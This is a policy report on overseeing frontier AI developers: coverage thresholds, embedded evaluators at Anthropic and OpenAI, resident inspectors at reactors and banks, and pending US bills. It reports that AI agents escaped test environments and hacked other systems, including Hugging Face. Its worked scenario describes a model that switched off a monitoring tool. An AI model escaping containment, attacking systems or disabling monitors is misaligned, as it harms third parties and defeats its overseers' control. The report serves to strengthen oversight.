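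Even when a threshold is clear, measurement error can leave it uncertain whether a company has crossed it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic also conceded there that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR's own estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks. The four-fifths rule has a similar problem with small groups, but there an auditor can collect more data.

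AI developers have better grounds for secrecy than employers do. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or reveal how it uses its computing power, risks that a table of job applicants by sex and race doesn't pose. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR reports two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key for public models. It believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

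The most serious difference is that frontier AI can cause harm before there is a customer to complain. In summer 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. A complaints line would also be of little use against models that a company uses only internally, which Apollo considers the source of some of the worst risks.

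Legislators also have less room to learn from failure with frontier AI. The Council could pass a weak law on police surveillance, read five years of reviews and then amend it. That approach is acceptable only if the harm in the meantime is tolerable, and the worst harms from frontier AI may not be.

### Which developers the laws cover

Laws on frontier AI mostly set their scope by how much computing a developer uses to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York State's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same two figures, and its duties begin in January 2027. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term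 for the risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can't easily cross these lines without noticing. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a developer runs 100,000 of them. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 100,000) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. It would pass the EU's threshold in under three. A purchase of that many chips leaves invoices and electricity contracts, so officials can check a developer's answer without asking what anyone was thinking. Under the city's hiring rule, coverage can depend on how much weight a recruiter gave a score.

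Unlike New York's hiring law, the EU Act also doesn't let companies make the final decision on whether its rules for dangerous models apply to them. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count, but the Commission decides, and it can also designate models below the threshold.

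These thresholds will become outdated, however. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2029. It would then fall outside California's law without being any safer. The revenue test has a similar gap, since a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has many sales. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, which reported no high-risk systems in state government, to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

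The main dispute about coverage in Europe is whether the Act applies to testing before a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company can argue that an agent that escaped was still being tested.

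The Commission can reply that the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from development, a duty that would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this is of limited help to the Commission, because the term refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and presumably nobody planned for the agents to get out. A court may have to decide. If it accepts the companies' reading, the Act would apply to frontier models only after the stage at which Apollo expects some of the worst risks.

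### What governments have been able to find out

New York's task force could only ask for information, and it saw four examples in eighteen months. The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but had published no findings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Digital Services Act case against X suggests that results could take a long time even if the Commission wins.

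Under a voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for, developers in the United States give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in October that the arrangement had become a de facto licensing system, so "voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore have little means of judging Lawfare's claim, and they can't tell whether the testers found anything serious or whether a developer changed a model as a result. Members of the city's task force could at least complain to the Council about what they had not seen.

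Legislators have been refused information too. On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from the public version. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing material, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

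This refusal was quicker and more candid than anything the city's task force received, but it left the committee in much the same position. The committee builds no models and could have read the report in private, but it would have had to protect the material from spies as well as competitors, and Anthropic could reasonably doubt that it was able to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give ongoing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company much as some bank examiners work inside large banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise that month, but the two companies then acted quite differently.

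Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, it decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. METR has the highest level, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's other staff are not allowed to see the team's work.

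In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each has its own task. METR, for instance, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

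OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce are limited in time and scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for a team of six. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms and concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, though he welcomes the programme and its partners.

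| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | About what the company's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
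| Redaction | Set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

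The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging restriction in the table. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. But the public will learn only about models already on sale, even though the Hugging Face attack came from a system still in development.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might well keep an employee with a serious worry quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal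 messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence redaction can remove. From August to October 2026, METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. It published its conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which seems to be a wider right than the October terms give it. It is too early to tell whether the narrower categories in those terms will allow more evidence to be published.

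The Gujarat experiment suggests asking who picks and pays the evaluators. The AI companies pick them, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff. The payment arrangements look better than New York's. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing. METR recently raised commitments of about $71 million. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates its models. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet.

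Goodfire looks more like a consultant than an auditor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's advice may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Companies can also stop cooperating. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A month after the paper was written, Anthropic announced terms that dealt with part of this complaint by giving up the veto, but the point about revocation still applies. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end unless OpenAI agrees to extend them.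 Anthropic's arrangement began only in October, so nobody yet knows how the company would respond to a finding that threatened an important release.

### California's first year

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this requirement when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

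Outsiders spotted this possible violation within days by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company published about the model. That hardly ever happened under Local Law 144.

In this dispute, OpenAI had also written the standard it had to meet. It read an unclear duty in that standard in the way that disrupted it least, as Edelman's theory would predict. It can also revise the framework for future models if it publishes and explains the change. A developer therefore runs less legal risk with a vague framework than with a precise one, which is presumably the opposite of what the law's sponsors wanted.

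California's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under the law, gave no view on the allegation. The office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public penalty seems to have followed. The office may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have looked, so outsiders know about as little as they do about an employer with no posted audit. Prosecutors are normally silent in such cases, but every developer could have learned how to read its own framework from a short public finding either way.

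The fines, at most $1 million per violation, may also be too small to change a release date. If waiting a month for better safeguards cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, it would save money by releasing on time and paying the fine, even if the attorney general were certain to act. Developers may still comply, because they also worry about their reputations and about the harm itself. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which is large enough to affect the decision.

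Better evidence about SB 53 should arrive at the start of 2027, when the state's emergency services office has to publish its first anonymised summary of the serious safety incidents that developers must report to it. A very short list would suggest that the reporting requirement is missing incidents, given how many the companies disclosed elsewhere in 2026.

### Where frontier oversight does better

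Evaluators of frontier AI can often tell readers what they were not allowed to see. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that its conclusions depended on redacted material. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its findings. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. By contrast, Local Law 144 does not require auditors to disclose that a client withheld data.

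They also disagree publicly with the companies they review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In another review, published on 20 October, METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing. New York's bias auditors seldom published anything so unwelcome to a client, although the law gave them little occasion to.

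Access is also much deeper than the city's task force had. When the research group SecureBio tested this kind of review on Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions in two months.

Some assessments cover the whole company instead of one product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the participating companies' most capable internal models and how the companies monitored their own use of AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independent of product releases. Unlike a bias audit of a single tool, such a review could reveal weak monitoring at a company even if every released model passed its tests.

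OpenAI's protocols also address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cooling-off periods, whereas New York's rule lets an auditor take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

Most of these improvements exist because particular companies agreed to them, and a less willing developer could refuse them all. But they give legislators a precedent to cite. When employers told the city that a stricter hiring rule was unworkable, nobody could point to a company that already followed one. A developer that objects to resident evaluators, or to reports it can't veto, will have to explain why it can't do what Anthropic already does.

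## Designing a frontier AI oversight body step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, but a law also has to work on developers that don't want to. The advocacy group ARI (2026), which wrote to the US Senate with other organisations in September, warned that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A legislature that wants to go beyond such commitments has nine main decisions to make. An experiment supports some of the recommendations below, repeated cases support others, and a few rest on reasoning alone.

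### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

The closest precedents for a permanent government presence inside AI companies are in nuclear power and banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally stations at least two inspectors at each commercial plant. Under its rules, the owner must give them a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to a regular employee's. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors normally stay at a plant for no more than seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

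Large US banks have permanent teams of federal examiners. Since 2004, federal law has barred a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the government. Congress acted after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank in Washington took a job with the bank.

Residents can still become too deferential. David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed bank supervisors for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, and one told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Residents can also miss what a company doesn't show them. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, even though it had about 65 federal examiners assigned to it. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the portfolio out of routine reports and the examiners had not followed up on repeated breaches of its risk limits.

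In other cases the inspectors knew enough, but their agency acted too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner money, but the agency's chairman disputed this.

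Failure reviews look only at disasters, so they can't show how often inspection prevents one. Two banking studies help fill this gap. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, examines what happened after a regional regulator of savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its examiners. The savings banks it supervised took more risks and failed more often than others. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, examines banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank, so the choice of inspector also matters.

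### 1. Who decides coverage (repeated cases)

Either the developer or the oversight body can decide whether the law applies to a model. New York's hiring rule and California's inventory of state systems left this decision to the organizations using the systems, and implausibly few declared any that were covered. A frontier law should make the developer report the facts, such as the computing power used to train the model, the earlier models it was built on and its test results. The body should then decide within 10 working days, and the model should count as covered until it does. The body also needs the power to cover a model below the computing threshold if it gives written reasons.

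This will sometimes require pointless work on a harmless model, which seems acceptable when there are only a few developers and an appeal takes weeks. An early sign of failure would be many declared figures just below the threshold, like the suspicious pollution readings in Gujarat.

### 2. Registration before training (reasoning alone)

An oversight body that first learns of a model at its release can't address risks during development. Developers could register a large training run with the body 30 days before it starts, giving its expected size, its purpose, the models it builds on and the executive responsible.

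The threshold for registration should be lower than the threshold for full duties. Registration might start at 10²⁵ operations and full duties at 10²⁶. Even 10²⁵ operations would take 100,000 chips nearly three days, so ordinary experiments would not need to be registered. The entries would interest competitors and spies, so the public version should perhaps give only the developer's name and the number of runs.

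No experiment shows that registering training runs reduces harm, and government algorithm registers have rarely led anyone to change a system. The case for registration is that inspectors can't ask about a model they don't know exists. If the oversight body keeps learning about models from journalists or incident reports, registration is failing.

### 3. Access without consent (repeated cases)

New York's task force learned little because it could only request information. The NRC's rule is a better model because it gives inspectors the same access as employees, which leaves little to negotiate. A frontier law could give resident evaluators the same access as the company's own risk staff, including to internal messages about safety, and let them speak privately with employees. A company that refuses should face a daily fine and a court order, without a new political decision at each stage.

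Developers will reasonably object that this increases the risk of leaks. After joining Goldman Sachs, a former New York Fed examiner obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague at the Fed. Goldman paid New York State's bank regulator $50 million over the leak in 2015. Evaluators should read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, on machines that log what they open, and they should face prosecution for leaks. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should stay with the developer, because evaluators can run tests without taking a copy.

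Slow replies are an obvious warning. A less obvious one is that a company lawyer attends every interview.

### 4. Reporting what nobody tested (repeated cases)

An evaluator should report the limits of its work as well as its conclusion, because a conclusion alone can mislead. In New York, some bias auditors declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' demographic data were missing. A report on a frontier model should list the versions and settings the team tested, the time it had, what it asked for and did not get, and any important risk it did not examine. It should also state how much the conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see.

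A public list of untested weaknesses could help attackers. The details can go in a confidential annex, as long as the public version discloses that the annex exists and which kinds of risk it covers.

The cases show that reports mislead readers when they don't mention gaps. It is only a reasonable guess that reporting the gaps will get them filled. If every report has the same limitations section, evaluators have probably started copying it.

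### 5. Who assigns and pays evaluators (an experiment)

Developers should pay into a common fund, and the oversight body should assign the evaluators, pay them a flat fee and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. This recommendation has the strongest evidence, though it comes from factory audits. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once plants could neither choose nor pay them and others repeated some of their readings.

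US policy was moving in the opposite direction in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House group called the SI Force had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Random assignment is difficult with so few qualified groups, several of which already work with the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. It seems best to make government employees the residents and have the body assign private specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

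Government employees can be captured too. A resident could stay with one developer for two years, much less than the NRC's limit, because evaluators can learn how a company works faster than a regulator can regain its independence. The two-year figure is a judgement, and a shorter stay would waste more training. Two people from different teams should sign each serious finding, and a senior evaluator should wait a year before joining a developer. If one resident team finds far less than the next team at the same company, the first was probably too lenient or badly trained.

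### 6. Inspection without complaints (a natural experiment)

Waiting for complaints failed in New York and would work even worse for models that a company uses only internally. Savings banks took more risks after losing their examiners, which is better evidence for regular inspection, though the banks that lost examiners were not chosen at random and banks differ from AI developers.

Residents should choose some of their own questions each month, and a separate team should visit without notice a few times a year. The visiting team might pick one past safety decision and check it against the company's logs. This work takes up the developer's engineers' time, which the body can limit by capping interview hours outside emergencies.

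Complaints from employees would still be valuable. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. If every finding in the first six months comes from the developer's own reports, the inspectors are not uncovering problems independently.

### 7. Power to delay or stop (repeated cases)

The Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse cases suggest that knowing about a problem is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't act promptly. Evidence from Gujarat supports the same conclusion, because pollution fell mostly at the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. The body should be able to order a repair by a fixed date, restrict how a developer uses a model, or shut the model down, because a regulator that can only order a total shutdown may hesitate to do so.

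It is hard to decide what should happen when testing runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposal that would let developers release a model if the government missed its deadline, because the testing requirement would then depend on the agency having enough staff. But if every release had to wait for an understaffed agency, developers would lose months through no fault of their own, and Congress might well repeal the law.

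A compromise is to give the body 30 days to finish its review, plus one 15-day extension if it explains the need in writing. If it still hasn't finished, the developer may give access to a limited group of monitored users, but a wide release has to wait if early tests found a dangerous ability. This still causes delay, which is the purpose of the power, but it stops the body's inefficiency from blocking harmless models.

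A stop order also depends on the developer being able to stop the system. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a separate bill that would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The body should test that ability in a drill. If overdue repairs kept accumulating and the body imposed no restrictions, that would suggest it is afraid to use its powers.

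### 8. A protected budget (reasoning alone)

Suppose five developers each have eight residents, another 40 people work centrally, and each employee costs $600,000 a year with overheads. The body would need $48 million a year, or $9.6 million per developer. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, its share over that period would be about 0.3% of that spending. The $600,000 figure is a guess, but cost would be a weak objection even if the true figure were twice as high. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) proposed authorising $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI centre under a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act.

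The oversight body's money could come from annual appropriations or from fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from fees, but Congress still votes on its budget. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can spend its fees without an annual vote, so its staff are better protected from a hostile Congress.

Fees carry their own risk of capture. Before it failed in 2008, Washington Mutual supplied up to about 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks could also change regulators by changing their charters. Each of five AI developers would supply an even larger share of the oversight body's income. The statute should therefore set the fees and prevent developers from choosing another regulator. Funded posts still empty after six months are the first thing to look for.

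### 9. Scheduled revision (reasoning, with one supporting case)

The outside review and compulsory hearing suggested for city laws would also suit a frontier law, with the first review after one year. The only supporting case is New York's reviews of police surveillance. The body could update technical rules, such as the list of required tests, every six months.

Some rules will outlast their usefulness. An automatic expiry date would remove them, but it would also let opponents end a good rule by doing nothing. It would be safer for each test to lapse after two years unless the body explains in writing why it still needs the test, while the basic duties to register and give access remain. Developers would have to adapt to frequent changes, though they already rewrite their own tests often. If the first review is late, later ones probably will be too.

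### Three bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress were discussing three serious bills on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

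| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model needs | No binding federal safety standard | Approval before release | Government-set standards, with tests before internal or external use |
| Power to stop | Emergency orders | Refusal of approval | Power to block release, and emergency orders |

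The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does well on access and reporting. A verification organisation could see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its work. The regulator could order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings. These rules would also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally.

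The July text is weaker on the other steps. The largest developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Registration would list companies and their owners, but not their models. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending billions could treat as a minor expense. The fees would cover only the cost of registration, so they would not pay for inspectors.

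Its thresholds also have gaps. The strictest duties would apply only to a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would be exempt from them. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although better training methods are likely to make lower ones necessary.

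The duty to hire a verifier is the bill's clearest example of how a lack of staff could quietly suspend a law. The duty would begin a year after the regulator licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the regulator had too few staff to license any, the duty would never begin.

The July text includes good safeguards against misuse of emergency orders. A first order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, the Commerce Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of that request, and the government would have to justify the order. But the Secretary could act only against an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that kept evading its monitors might be alarming long before anyone could show that it posed such a risk.

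MONITOR would go further by requiring approval before release. A regulator can refuse approval more easily than it can issue an emergency order, because the developer has to make its case first. But a release rule does not by itself control what a company does internally. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions, but his bill relies on outside verification organisations for testing.

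The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the design recommended here, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would impose civil penalties. The evaluators would need to be rotated and barred from quickly taking jobs with developers, or the bill could repeat the banks' problems.

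Its main weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers would start almost at once. If AI progress continues at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring roughly three years of progress at the old rate. Registration and access need few technical rules, so Congress could start both within 90 days and leave the testing standards for later.

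All three bills leave the oversight body's independence at risk. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Secretary would appoint the regulator's head and could issue or lift an emergency order without the head's agreement. Giving the head a fixed term and a duty to publish any disagreement with the Secretary would make interference harder to hide. State attorneys general could also enforce parts of the bill, which makes them a useful backup to the regulator.

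Companies can also influence a law before it passes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER. Legislators should be especially careful with a developer's suggestions on coverage and on who picks the evaluators, because changes to either can weaken every later step.

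### A developer says its model is exempt

Some lawmakers have worried about internal models since OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models.

Suppose a developer trains a small model on the answers of its own larger model, which the law covers. The small model is nearly as capable, and the developer plans to let it write and run code inside the company. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer says it is exempt because it falls below the threshold of 10²⁶. FRONTIER's July text might well support that claim, since it counts the computing used for earlier models that a developer modifies, but apparently not for a model whose answers are only used as training data.

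Under a weak design, the company's lawyers write a memo on the day the model goes into use, and nobody outside the company sees it. On day 40 an engineer mentions the model to a visiting evaluator, whose contract covers only other models. The evaluator asks for access, and the company refuses on day 55. The regulator sends the company a letter on day 70, but the law sets no deadline for a reply, and the company answers on day 130, citing trade secrets. On day 200 the regulator decides that the model is probably covered and prepares to sue. The company retires the model on day 230 and says it no longer matters whether the model was covered.

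The company may have been right about the law throughout, but outsiders would see only that it had filed nothing. The same problem, known as null compliance, made New York's hiring law hard to judge.

A strong design would handle the same claim before training starts.

1. Day 1: The developer registers the run and claims an exemption. A named executive signs the form, which identifies the larger model.
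2. Day 14: The body's coverage officer rules that the law applies, because the new model learned from a covered one and the developer expects similar abilities.
3. Day 21: The developer appeals. The model stays covered in the meantime.
4. Day 31: Training starts on schedule and takes about 12 days on 100,000 chips.
5. Day 35: Three people who took no part in the first decision reject the appeal. They publish a short reason that reveals no technical secrets.
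6. Day 44: Resident evaluators begin testing, while a small group of employees uses the model under monitoring.
7. Day 74: The evaluators report that the model sometimes switched off a monitoring tool. They also report that they had no time to test it in large teams of agents. The body's director allows it to write code but bars it from changing training systems until the developer fixes the problem.
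8. Day 104: A second team repeats the test, finds the problem gone and closes the finding. The restriction on large teams remains until someone has tested them.

If the developer had been right, the coverage officer would have granted the exemption on day 14, before training was due to start, and the developer would have had to do little more than fill in a form. If the developer had never registered, the residents could have found the run in the company's records of chip use. They might miss it if the developer rented computing elsewhere, so the law should also require large computing providers to report such rentals.

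This design ensures that someone outside the company decides whether to test the model for dangerous behaviour, and does so while the results can still affect how the company uses the model. It cannot guarantee that the evaluators find every dangerous behaviour.

### Judging the body after a year

The body should publish a few measures of its own performance from the start, so it can't choose flattering ones later. The targets here are suggestions, and a trial with one or two developers would help set better ones.

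| Measure | Good result after a year | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Working days from request to access | Median under 5, none over 20 | Evaluators may stop asking for things they expect the company to refuse |
| Share of serious findings closed on time, after the body's own check | At least 80%, with none open for six months | Staff may call findings minor to avoid missing the target |
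| Share of known large training runs that developers registered in time | Nearly all | It leaves out runs that nobody has discovered |
| Share of repeated tests that support the first result | At least 80% | Both teams may use the same flawed method |
| Posts filled, and evaluators who left for developers | 90% filled, few departures | A full office may still lack experience |
| Share of the body's own deadlines met | At least 90% | Staff may rush difficult cases |

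The number of models the body restricted is also worth publishing, but it should have no target. Zero could mean that every model was safe or that the body was timid, and a quota would encourage needless restrictions.

With only five developers, small changes can move these percentages a lot. If the body made 20 serious findings, closing 80% of them instead of 60% would mean closing four more. Judging whether the body is failing requires looking at those four, because one ignored warning about a dangerous model could matter more than all 19 other findings.

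Someone outside the body should calculate the figures. FRONTIER's July text already calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on verification organisations and their independence. Congress could also assign the office these calculations and give it access to the unredacted findings.
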